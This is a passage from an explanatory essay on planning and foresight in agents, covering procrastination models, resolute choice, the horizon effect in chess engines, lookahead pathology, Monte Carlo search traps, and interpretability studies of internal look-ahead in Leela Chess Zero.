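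Foresight can also make matters worse. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin studied activities that a person must do exactly once within a set time. They found that foresight reduces procrastination when the effort comes first, but makes people act too soon when the reward comes first. A four-step example shows both effects. The agent has either a chore that takes 4, 6, 9 or 14 units of effort at steps 1 to 4 respectively, or a treat worth those same amounts. As before, it gives later steps half weight.

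| Agent | Chore | Treat |
|---|---|---|
| equal weight on all steps | step 1, cost 4 | step 4, worth 14 |
| naive | step 4, cost 14 | step 3, worth 9 |
| sophisticated | step 2, cost 6 | step 1, worth 4 |
| resolute | step 2, cost 6 | step 4, worth 14 |

The naive agent puts the chore off three times, because half of the next cost is always less than the present cost. The sophisticated agent knows that it would wait at step 3, so at step 2 it compares a cost of 6 now with half of 14, and does the chore. With the treat, the same reasoning works against it. It knows that at step 3 it would take 9 rather than wait for 14, so at step 2 it would take 6, which is more than half of 9. At step 1 it therefore takes 4, which is more than half of 6.

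Sophisticated agents can also end up with a plan that is worse than another no matter what happens. According to *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of McClennen's book on the subject, a sophisticated agent will sometimes pay someone else for a service it could have performed itself. In the chore example, it pays for a commitment that the resolute agent gets free.

The chapter also describes the main objection to resolute choice, which is that nobody can do it. On this view, an agent that reaches a later step always chooses as if it were starting afresh, so agents that set out to be resolute end up behaving naively. In Lotito's account, McClennen partly answers this by arguing that resolute choice is possible when sticking to the plan benefits the agent by both its earlier and its later standards.

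The single chore fails that condition because, at step 2, the agent prefers never doing it (0) to doing it now (−2). A chore that recurs at every step can meet the condition. At any step, a policy of always doing the chore scores −2 for the present one and +1 for each later one, which beats never doing any of them as long as at least three more remain.

The objection is weaker for software, because a program can store a plan and follow it without recalculating, though this doesn't settle whether it should.

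### Is it rational to stick to a plan?

Strotz thought it irrational to follow a plan that no longer looks best merely because it once did. Several philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that Michael Bratman regards people as planning creatures, whose plans structure their later reasoning and let them achieve complex goals. For example, a person who intends to visit the bank on Tuesday can arrange that day's other errands around the visit. Plans are useful only if people treat them as commitments. Bratman holds that rationality favours keeping to a plan as long as there is no problem with it. He also thinks a planner should consider how the choice will look once the plan is complete and, other things being equal, avoid changes they will later regret.

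This account also covers cases in which preferences don't change. In a puzzle by Warren Quinn, a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each move looks worthwhile, yet the highest settings are excruciating. Looking further ahead each week doesn't help if he still accepts every move that improves on the current setting. Bratman's planner picks a stopping point in advance and keeps to it, because continuing one step at a time leads to regret.

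Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that such cases need a plan. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to surf the web loses nothing by surfing for one more second, but will miss the deadline if they surf for too long. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, the person only has to stop in good time, whether or not they chose a time beforehand. But the person still has to consider the memo as a whole, because comparing this second with the next will never give them a reason to stop.

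Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle presents the strongest form of the objection that commitment is irrational. A billionaire will pay a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness, and by the afternoon the money has either arrived or not, so drinking it gains nothing. McClennen and David Gauthier hold that someone who was right to adopt the plan to drink the toxin should carry it out. Many philosophers find this absurd. The regret condition gives a more modest answer, because a person who refuses the toxin has no reason to regret it that evening, unlike a person who keeps postponing a worthwhile chore.

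A related worry is that if resolving to do something creates a reason to do it, people could make any foolish action rational just by resolving to do it. In *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, Sun replies by comparing resolutions with promises, which also give people reasons they did not have before. Bratman has more recently moved away from the idea that rational people act against their current preferences. He now suggests that a good plan may create pressure to change those preferences.

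### How often should an agent reconsider?

Computer scientists used Bratman's idea to ask how often an agent should reconsider its plans. An agent that never reconsiders will carry on with plans that can no longer succeed, but constant reconsideration may take up the time it needs to act. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this trade-off in a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores by reaching holes before they disappear. Holes keep appearing and disappearing while the agent plans. *Bold* agents finished their current plan before making another, and *cautious* agents replanned after every step.

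The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones lost time on replanning that rarely changed anything. The cautious agents did better in a fast-changing world, where bold agents kept heading for holes that had disappeared and ignored new ones nearby. The experiments also supported *filtering*, in which an agent dismisses most options that do not fit its current plan and considers only a few. Later experiments with an enhanced Tileworld found that the value of filtering depends considerably on the environment.

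An agent using chained lookahead is as cautious as possible, since it reconsiders its plan at every step. The Tileworld results suggest that this suits a fast-changing world when planning takes little time. But in those experiments, reconsidering does harm mostly by using up time. The agent with the chore would still lose out if planning were instantaneous, because it can postpone the chore each time it recalculates.

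### Drift and revision

An agent that pursues a distant goal well will often change course, so a change of plan is not necessarily a sign of failure. Crawford's account of the consistent planner provides a way to tell good changes from bad ones. A complete plan is conditional, for example "take the bridge, but if it is closed, take the tunnel." New information can change which branch a consistent planner follows, but not how it ranks complete plans.

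A change of course is therefore a *justified revision* if the agent would have chosen it from the start with the information it has now. It is *harmful drift* if the agent would have rejected it even with that information and it serves the original goal less well. The driver who turns towards the other station is revising, while the agent that postpones its chore is drifting, since it had all the relevant information when it made the plan. This test applies only while the original goal still stands, so dropping an old task when a user assigns a new one is not drift.

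The distinction is harder to apply to agents with limited computing power. A chess engine may drop its plan because a deeper search has found a refutation, even though the refutation already followed from the rules and the position. Such a change is a revision, since the engine would have made it earlier if it had searched further. This explanation soon stops applying to the agent with the growing prize, which sees a larger reward at every step and waits each time. Good estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so an agent that always corrects its estimates in the same direction should have allowed for those corrections in its first plan.

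To apply the test to a real agent, observers need to know what the agent had learned by the time it changed course. They can then give a fresh copy the original goal and the new information, and see which plan it makes. This matters for goal drift in language-model agents, where a long record of actions may contain both good reasons to change course and distractions. But a fresh copy may share the original's bias. If the chore is due when the copy starts, the copy will postpone it too, so observers also have to ask for its plan from a point before the chore is due.

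## What is the horizon effect, and how did game engines reduce it?

A chess program can keep putting off a loss, much as the agent with the chore keeps putting off its work. Its objective, the result of the game, stays the same, but it postpones the loss because its search stops at a fixed depth. Researchers had noticed such behaviour in game programs since the 1950s. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called it the *horizon effect* and used it to argue that the leading programs of the time could never reach master level.

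### Minimax search to a fixed depth

A chess program that looks ahead has to account for an opponent with the opposite aim. *Minimax* search assumes that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Suppose that White has two moves and that positive scores favour White. Black's replies to the first move lead to positions scored +3 and −1, and Black's replies to the second lead to +1 and 0. Black would choose −1 after the first move and 0 after the second, so White should play the second. A deeper search works back from the last positions it examines to the present one, one ply (a single player's move) at a time, taking the highest score where White moves and the lowest where Black moves.

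Most chess programs add *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. Once the program has found that the second move guarantees 0, it can reject the first after finding a single reply worth −1, without examining the other reply. The number of positions still grows exponentially with depth. In 1974 the best programs searched about five plies, and Berliner estimated in *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) that every two extra plies multiplied the computing time by about 20.

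The program applies a *static evaluation* to each position where the search stops. This formula scores the position as it stands, mostly by counting pieces, and the score becomes the leaf value. By convention, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Anything the formula misses does not affect the choice of move. For example, a program that searches one ply will capture a defended rook with its queen, because the recapture comes on the second ply.

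### Postponed losses and premature gains

In the *negative* horizon effect, the program makes damaging moves that only delay a loss. Suppose a program searches six plies ahead and cannot save its queen, which its opponent will capture on the sixth. If it first offers a rook, the offer and the capture take two plies, which moves the loss of the queen to the eighth, outside the search. The program therefore compares a loss of 9 points with a loss of 5 and gives up the rook. Two plies later, the queen is again six plies from capture, and the program has lost 5 points without saving it. If it has something else to offer, it may well do the same again.

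Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, retells an example from Berliner's thesis in which Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. A three-ply search finds that if the bishop retreats, a pawn advance will trap it. But White can first push a pawn that Black has to take. The bishop's retreat is then the third ply, and the advance that traps it is the fourth, which the search doesn't reach. The program therefore scores this line as losing a pawn but saving the bishop. On its next turn the threat is still there, so it gives up a rook for a bishop to postpone the loss again. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a large advantage into a hopeless position.

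A *ladder* in the board game Go can hide a loss much further away. Players capture a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the group has only one such point left. The defender adds a stone there, which gives the group two empty points, and the attacker fills one of them. These moves repeat in a zigzag across the board until the group reaches the edge, where it can't extend any further and the attacker captures it. Each round takes two plies, so a group that can run for 15 rounds is about 30 plies from capture. In a six-ply search, the group is still alive after three rounds, so the program scores the first extension as a rescue. A program that repeats this search every turn will keep adding stones to a group that is already lost. Human beginners soon learn to follow a ladder to its end, because nearly every move in it is forced.

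The *positive* horizon effect makes a program take a gain too early. In one of Berliner's positions, White has a knight, a bishop and a pawn close to promotion. A program searching three plies ahead pushes the pawn at once, because Black must then give up a knight to stop it. This leaves White to checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is slow and difficult. Two quiet bishop moves would have forced the pawn through to become a queen. Like the agent in the orchard that picks berries, the program takes the smaller gain because the larger one lies just outside its search.

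Berliner thought more search was usually the wrong fix for this second form. A program can't search far enough to find the best moment to use every advantage, so it needs to treat some advantages as lasting, such as the pawn, which he compared to money in the bank.

### Quiescence search and extensions

A static evaluation is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so *quiescence search* continues past the normal limit until the position is quiet. In its simplest form, the side to move can either accept the static score or try a capture. If it captures, the opponent has the same choice, and the search ends when neither side can improve its score by capturing. Few moves are captures, so this takes much less computation than searching every move to the same depth.

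Quiescence search stops the program from taking a defended rook with its queen, but it does not prevent the bishop error, because the pawn advance that traps the bishop is not a capture. Berliner pointed out that a program that searches all moves at first and only captures later can push a problem from the first stage into the second, where the search no longer detects it. He proposed dropping the fixed depth limit and searching until every feature in the evaluation had settled, not just the piece count.

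To save computation, most engine authors had their programs search certain lines deeper than the rest. Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program followed each new best line for another two plies to check that its advantage lasted. Berliner noted that this exposes threats that take one move to carry out but not threats that take two. *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* (Friedel, 2020) says that in the 1980s some authors had their programs follow suspicious lines a few plies further, and those programs became increasingly hard to catch out.

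Checks need special treatment because the opponent has to answer them at once. The engine author Robert Hyatt explains in *Re: What is horizon effect?* (2006) that a program whose queen is trapped can give check after check until the search reaches its depth limit, so the queen appears safe. A *check extension* makes the search one ply deeper after each check. A check and its answer then use up one ply of the depth limit instead of two, so the program needs about twice as many checks to hide the same loss.

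*Singular extensions* apply the same idea to other forced moves. The program tests whether one move is better than all the alternatives by a set margin. If it is, the player has little choice, and the program searches that move a ply deeper. This helps in long forcing sequences, including many sacrifices made only for delay. It helps less with slow threats, because a player can usually carry them out in several ways and the opponent has several reasonable replies.

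The Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* records a 1998 exchange in which Hyatt suggested that programmers could do little about the effect except make programs faster. Amir Ban, another engine author, disagreed. He replied that exposure to horizon effects usually limits a program's strength more than its search depth does, and that searching deeper everywhere is a poor way to reduce that exposure. Neither thought that programmers could remove the effect completely.

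### Deeper search and learned evaluation

Berliner said that searching deeper only moves the horizon further away. It still helps a great deal in practice, because players run out of ways to delay a loss. In an example that the wiki takes from Tony Marsland's survey of computer chess, a bishop is attacking Black's queen. Black can put four pawns in the bishop's way one after another, and the bishop takes each of them. This fills eight plies, so an eight-ply search may score the position as if Black had lost four pawns but saved the queen. A deep enough search finds that the queen is lost anyway.

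Friedel describes a similar position in which Black wins easily by giving up a rook. But many programs of the early 1980s gave up four pawns to save the rook, and drew. In 2020 he gave the position to a small engine running in a web browser, and it won even with a thousandth of a second per move. *Research Re: search & Re-search* (2024) notes that several studies found a strong link between deeper search and better play.

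Better evaluation reduces the need for deep search. Programmers used to choose the features in the evaluation formula and set their weights by hand. A neural network trained on the results of many games can learn to score a trapped bishop as lost before anyone attacks it, so the search doesn't have to reach the capture. Smaller errors in the leaf values also lower the bound on the losses those errors can cause. Some of these networks appear to look a few moves ahead internally.

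Evaluation without search remains unreliable, though. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, sampled many chess positions ten plies into the game and scored them with the engine Stockfish 13, first without search and then with a 20-ply search. The no-search scores of winning and losing positions overlapped considerably, especially among positions reached by strong play.

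Engines have particular trouble with a *fortress*, a position in which the side with fewer pieces has a defence that the opponent cannot break. The extra pieces give the stronger side a high score in every position that the search reaches, and searching ten plies deeper only reaches more such positions. The game is a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but that is 100 plies away, and the stronger side can restart the count by moving a pawn. In a comment on Friedel's article, a reader described a position of this type in which White gives up a rook and a pawn to reach a draw. The reader reported that most engines still scored it as a win for Black. This is one player's observation from 2020, and newer engines may handle the position better.

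### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Around 1980, Don Beal and Dana Nau independently found artificial games in which deeper minimax search leads to worse moves. Researchers call this *lookahead pathology*. It differs from the horizon effect because a deep enough search would remove the horizon effect in any given position.

Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, compared two kinds of game played on a board of squares, each marked as a win for one player or the other. The players take turns to divide the board into equal strips and keep one of them, until a single square decides the game. In P-games, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, each square's mark is random. In N-games, every move adds or subtracts a point, and the mark depends on the total, so positions that are close together in the game tree tend to be similarly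 good. In both games, the program scored a position by the share of winning squares left. Nau counted how often it chose a winning move over a losing one. These results are for games of seven moves with five options at each move:

| Search depth | Correct choices in P-games | Correct choices in N-games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 plies | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 plies | 55.9% | 99.2% |
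| 4 plies | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 plies | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 plies | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give 50%. In P-games, the program did worse with every extra ply until the search came close enough to the end of the game for the evaluation to make no errors. Minimax picks the highest or lowest score at each ply, and an extreme score may come from an error as easily as from a good position. If neighbouring positions have nothing in common, these errors build up and soon hide the real differences between positions. P-games of this length with only two options per move showed no such decline.

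Chess has many options per move, yet deeper search clearly improves play. Nau attributes this to the fact that a chess move changes only a small part of the board, so neighbouring positions tend to be about equally strong. Pearl agreed that such similarity could remove the pathology but, as Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko report, doubted that chess has enough of it, since one bad move can spoil almost any position. He instead emphasised early endings. In his analysis of P-games, each extra ply must cut the evaluation error by more than half to prevent pathology, but this is no longer necessary if some lines end early at random. In chess, a search that reaches checkmate gets an exact value for that position.

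Both explanations may be right, and experiments suggest that chess is fairly well protected. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Beal and Martin Smith found in 1994 that deeper search improved chess play even when the leaf values were random numbers. This is probably because the highest of many random numbers is usually higher than the highest of a few, so the search favours positions where its own side has many moves. Such positions tend to be good.

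Looking further ahead can still lead to worse decisions. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found cases of this in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. They linked the problem to many options per move, low similarity between neighbouring positions and evaluations that take only a few different values.

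### Traps in Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax worked badly in Go, where each turn has many possible moves and nobody could write a good evaluation formula. Most strong Go programs since the late 2000s have used *Monte Carlo tree search* instead. In each round, the program follows the most promising moves down the tree, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it estimates the value, originally by playing random moves to the end of the game, and includes the result in the average for every position on the path. Over thousands of rounds, the program searches good lines deeply and the rest very little.

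This selectivity can cause a search to miss dangers only a few moves away. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied *search traps*, moves after which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. A level-5 trap is one that a six-ply minimax search is certain to find. They examined positions from 200 chess grandmaster games and found traps of level 5 or less in about 12% of the positions 47 plies into the game.

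The researchers then tested whether Monte Carlo search would detect such traps, on a scale where −1 means a certain loss. It found the level-3 trap. In a position with a level-5 trap, it scored the losing move at −0.066, almost the same as the −0.056 it gave the move it ranked best. Even when they started the search after the losing move and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed to prove the loss, the score stayed above −0.15. Nearly 70% of the search effort went to positions more than five plies deep, well past the refutation. Monte Carlo search averages results, so one winning reply among many harmless ones changes the score only slightly until the search concentrates on it, whereas minimax assumes that the opponent will play it.

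Replacing the random games with a better evaluation did not solve the problem. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) used the evaluation from an established chess program. Even with 50,000 rounds per move, the Monte Carlo player was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search with the same evaluation. They argued that Go has few such traps because players win by building up territory across the whole board, while a chess game can end suddenly with the loss of the king. AlphaZero later played excellent chess using a form of Monte Carlo search in which a trained network evaluated positions and suggested which moves to examine first.

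Monte Carlo search can suffer from lookahead pathology too. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested it on artificial games in which they controlled how often a wrong move loses. When every wrong move lost, more search led to worse decisions at every setting they tried. When about half of the wrong moves lost, the effect almost disappeared. They did not establish whether it occurs in real games.

The best-known failure of a program of this kind came in March 2016, in the fourth of five games between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo search with a policy network, a neural network that suggests moves, and a value network, another that estimates the chance of winning. It had won the first three games, but it replied badly to Lee's 78th move, which surprised the commentators, and eventually lost.

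WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said at the time that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79. Its value network then put its chance of winning at about 70%, and that estimate fell sharply only at move 87. So for eight plies, AlphaGo kept choosing moves based on an estimate that was far too high.

AlphaGo's search had no fixed depth limit, although the delay resembles a horizon effect. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional Go player, reviewed the game and concluded that Lee's move did not work. AlphaGo had therefore missed a correct answer. Aja Huang of DeepMind later explained that the policy network had not guided the search to the right continuation, which suggests that the delay came more from unexamined moves and poor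 evaluation than from a lack of depth. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review by a company that sells Go analysis, the later engine KataGo kept a comfortable lead after the same move.

### Berliner's prediction

Berliner predicted that programs whose computation grows exponentially with depth would never play at master level. He argued that a master has to look 14 plies ahead at least once in a game, and he noted that programs had hardly improved between 1968 and 1973. He proposed examining far fewer positions and analysing each one much more thoroughly. His own program, CAPS-II, regularly searched ten plies ahead by considering only a few moves at each turn. It solved many tactical problems but played complete games poorly.

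The best programs reached master level in the early 1980s, mainly with the approach Berliner had rejected. Marsland's survey *Computer Chess and Search* describes how Cray Blitz, winner of the 1983 computer world championship, began as a selective program that discarded some moves in every position. Its developers found that the time saved was often not worth the risk, and a faster computer allowed them to stop discarding moves in this way. Berliner also changed his approach. Dr. Dobb's reports that in 1985 he helped develop Hitech, which used special chips to generate moves quickly.

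Berliner's figures show how much he underestimated how far hardware would improve. He estimated that the search grew by a factor of 5 or 6 per ply, so a 14-ply search would end in roughly 6 to 78 billion positions. That was hopeless in 1974, but IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could evaluate 50 to 100 billion positions in three minutes.

His diagnosis has held up better than his forecast. Engines needed quiescence search and extensions because a fixed depth limit does cause the errors he described. AlphaZero also moved partway towards his alternative by examining far fewer positions than conventional engines and spending much more computation on each.

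### Playing well without a plan

Berliner also thought that a program needed global goals. In one of his endgames, White can win by walking the king around the edge of the board to attack Black's pawns. A five-ply program of the time would move the king to the centre, because its formula rewarded central squares. On the next turn it would find no better square and have to step back.

Modern engines still run a new search for each move. They reuse some stored results from earlier searches to save time, but they don't have to follow an earlier plan. They can still carry out manoeuvres that last many moves, because search and evaluation make up for each other's weaknesses. The search finds sudden events, such as captures and checkmates, that a static evaluation easily misses. The evaluation accounts for slow advantages, such as a safer king or a better pawn structure, whose effects lie beyond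 the search depth.

Progress on the board also carries over to the next search. Once the king has taken three steps towards the pawns, the next search starts three steps closer and is more likely to find the win. An engine can still waste time. If a win takes 12 plies and the search covers 20, a line that wastes eight plies first may score the same as one that starts on the win at once. An engine that breaks such ties at random could put off the win at every turn, like the agent with the growing prize. Programmers therefore give a faster checkmate a higher score than a slower one.

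Chess suits this way of playing unusually well because the program has an exact model of the rules, and the position holds nearly all the information about the game so far that the next search needs.

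## Do trained game-playing networks plan internally?

Most chess engines search many thousands of positions before each move, but some neural networks play well without search. Leela Chess Zero, which is modelled on AlphaZero, normally combines a policy network with Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network can also play alone, choosing each move after a single pass over the current position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the policy network alone reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

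A game-playing network might look ahead internally, working out future moves as its activations pass from layer to layer, or it might rely on learned pattern judgements. For example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network can recognise that pattern without working out what happens next. Leela's policy network was trained to imitate the results of searches by an earlier network, so it may have learned to look ahead or only to predict those results without looking ahead. Strong play can't settle the question, because a network with good enough pattern judgements has little need to simulate future moves.

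### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which copy information between squares. A head computes a weight for every pair of squares that sets how much information passes from one to the other. At the end, the network scores each move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

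Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores future moves on the squares involved. To test this, they needed positions in which looking ahead would matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line for both sides. They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, and then those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves.

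The first test used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made a second version of the position with one small change, such as an added or missing piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's move but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that simple patterns were unlikely to explain the difference. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

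They measured the effect in *log odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct move. Patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and those where the first and third moves land. These effects averaged only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

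The most important square also changes from layer to layer. In the example, it is the altered square in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. One would expect this order if the network works out the rook move first and then uses it to choose the knight move.

One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, appears to do part of this transfer. It often gives a large weight to the path from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

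Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, they stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from passing on information from that move's landing square. If the piece was a rook, the rook heads could no longer compute what it would attack from there. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or a random square made little difference.

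The researchers also trained a probe to predict where the third move lands. The probe, which scores pairs of squares much as an attention head does, reached 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. The patching and ablation results show that the network also uses this information.

This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but it does not show how often. The puzzles were tactical and hard for the weaker network, and many began with a sacrifice. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. In quiet positions, Leela may rely mostly on patterns.

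### Longer lines and alternative moves

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play to its third move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth, six plies after the move the network has to choose. Probes could still identify its destination square more often than in a random network, but their accuracy was low. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

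Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in puzzles where the opponent had just moved to the square the player had moved to, as in a capture, and the player then moved somewhere else. It had almost no effect when the player's next move went to the square the opponent had just moved to. The head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out responded to the same arrangement whether it occurred early or late in the line. This suggests that the network applies one learned operation at several points in the future.

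Cruz also looked for signs that the network compares different lines. In 609 puzzles, Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Disturbing the square of the *third* move in one line often raised the probability of the *first* move in the other line. This would make sense if the probability of each first move depends partly on the moves that follow it, so that damage to one line favours the other.

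These results make Leela look more like an ordinary search program, but the search they describe is short and uneven. Its depth depends on the type of position, and different heads handle lines that end in checkmate and lines that don't. Cruz accepts that the tests cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The boundary between the two may not be sharp, since a pattern that links a future move to the present one does part of what a search does.

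### Correct solutions that the network overrides

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) shows that even when Leela has found the best line internally, it often does not play the first move of that line. The paper uses the *logit lens*, which applies a network's output stage to the activations in a middle layer. This shows which move the network would choose without its later layers.

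They had the resulting players compete against each other. Strength rose in three phases: quickly up to layer 5, slowly until about layer 10, and quickly again at the end. (The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.)

| Last layer used | Chess rating |
|---|---|
| None, input only | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

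The preferred move also changed recognisably across the layers. In one puzzle with a checkmate in two, the early layers favoured greedy captures, layer 9 favoured a check, and layer 12 favoured bringing a rook into play. The full network chose the correct knight sacrifice.

In many other puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first, but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the full network could finish the winning line after the correct first move, meaning it gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the preceding moves had been played.

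The researchers repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles to check whether look-ahead had failed, which would be the simplest explanation. The mechanism was clearly working, though the effects were somewhat smaller than before. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Cutting the single attention weight lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

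The moves suggest another cause. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and most of the correct first moves are checks or captures. In 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Leela also has a *value head*, a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A program that looked one ply ahead and compared just these two positions would therefore nearly always have chosen the correct move.

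Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they took features such as king safety from Stockfish 8, an older engine with a hand-written evaluation. For each layer ℓ, they computed

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m,$$

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and Δc_m is the amount by which the move changes feature c. The result is the change to expect if one picks moves with that layer's probabilities. Early and middle layers favoured attacks on the enemy king and threats against enemy pieces. Late layers gave more weight to protecting their own side.

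The researchers then tried to reverse this preference by *steering*, adding a fixed list of numbers to a layer's activations while the network runs. They computed the list from ordinary positions, not from puzzles. The best version acted on layer 13 and made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had failed without steering and failed 129 that it had solved without steering. Steering in random directions helped much less.

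This supports the explanation but does not prove all of it. Tactical puzzles often reward bold moves, so steering the network towards attack should raise its score even on puzzles where it had never found the solution. With steering, the network did solve 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Sandmann and colleagues also don't know how the network implements its preference for safety, and they ran their causal tests on only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in several.

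The researchers ruled out the alternative explanation that training had rewarded the safe move. The policy network learns to match how often a search visits each move. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so training on these positions would have rewarded the correct move. The network was probably never trained on them and applied a preference that works well in ordinary games.

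Removing the final layer would be a poor remedy because, although the override happens mostly in the last part of that layer, the layer also adds about 600 rating points. The full engine still solves the forgotten puzzles if it searches enough. Search takes longer on these puzzles with the final layer's suggested moves than with the previous layer's, but it is faster on puzzles that the network already solves.

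### Why finding an algorithm does not settle what drives behaviour

Look-ahead can affect a network's output without deciding which move it ranks first. Suppose a network has only two moves available, a sacrifice and a quiet move. Look-ahead adds 2 points to the sacrifice's score, and a learned bias toward safety adds 3 points to the quiet move's. If a softmax converts the scores to probabilities, the sacrifice has a probability of 27% with look-ahead and 5% without it. A researcher who switches off look-ahead will therefore measure a large causal effect, although the quiet move is more likely in both cases.

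Patching and ablation show that a mechanism contributes to the output, but predicting the network's choice also requires knowing what competes with that mechanism and how often each prevails. Sandmann and colleagues give one figure of this kind, for the forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was on top in the second-to-last layer. Cutting the single attention weight removed the move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, the correct move stayed on top, perhaps because other heads carry similar information.

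Mistakes are just as hard to interpret. In many cases where Leela missed a checkmate in two, it had already found the solution internally, so an observer would be wrong to conclude from the miss that it cannot look two moves ahead. A small change in its activations, or in the kind of position it faces, could lead it to use that ability.

A newer Leela network shows a similar weakness. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*) broke its computation into many small features and traced how these led to each candidate move. In the position they studied most closely, White can give checkmate at once with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the checkmate's lower probability to features that overrated the need to defend another pawn. This was mainly a case study, but it used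 a different network and method from those of Sandmann and colleagues.

### A Sokoban agent that carries its plan along

The Leela network in these studies receives only the current position and keeps nothing from one move to the next. Even if it looks seven moves ahead, it has to rebuild the whole line on its next turn, which makes it a case of chained lookahead. An agent with memory can keep a plan and revise it. The best evidence of this comes from Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target.

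In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. A push that looks like progress can make the level unsolvable, though this may not become clear until many steps later. Researchers usually use levels with four boxes and four targets, and generate them by computer so that an agent can't memorise them all. The agent gets a small reward for each box on a target, a large one for finishing the level and a small penalty for every step.

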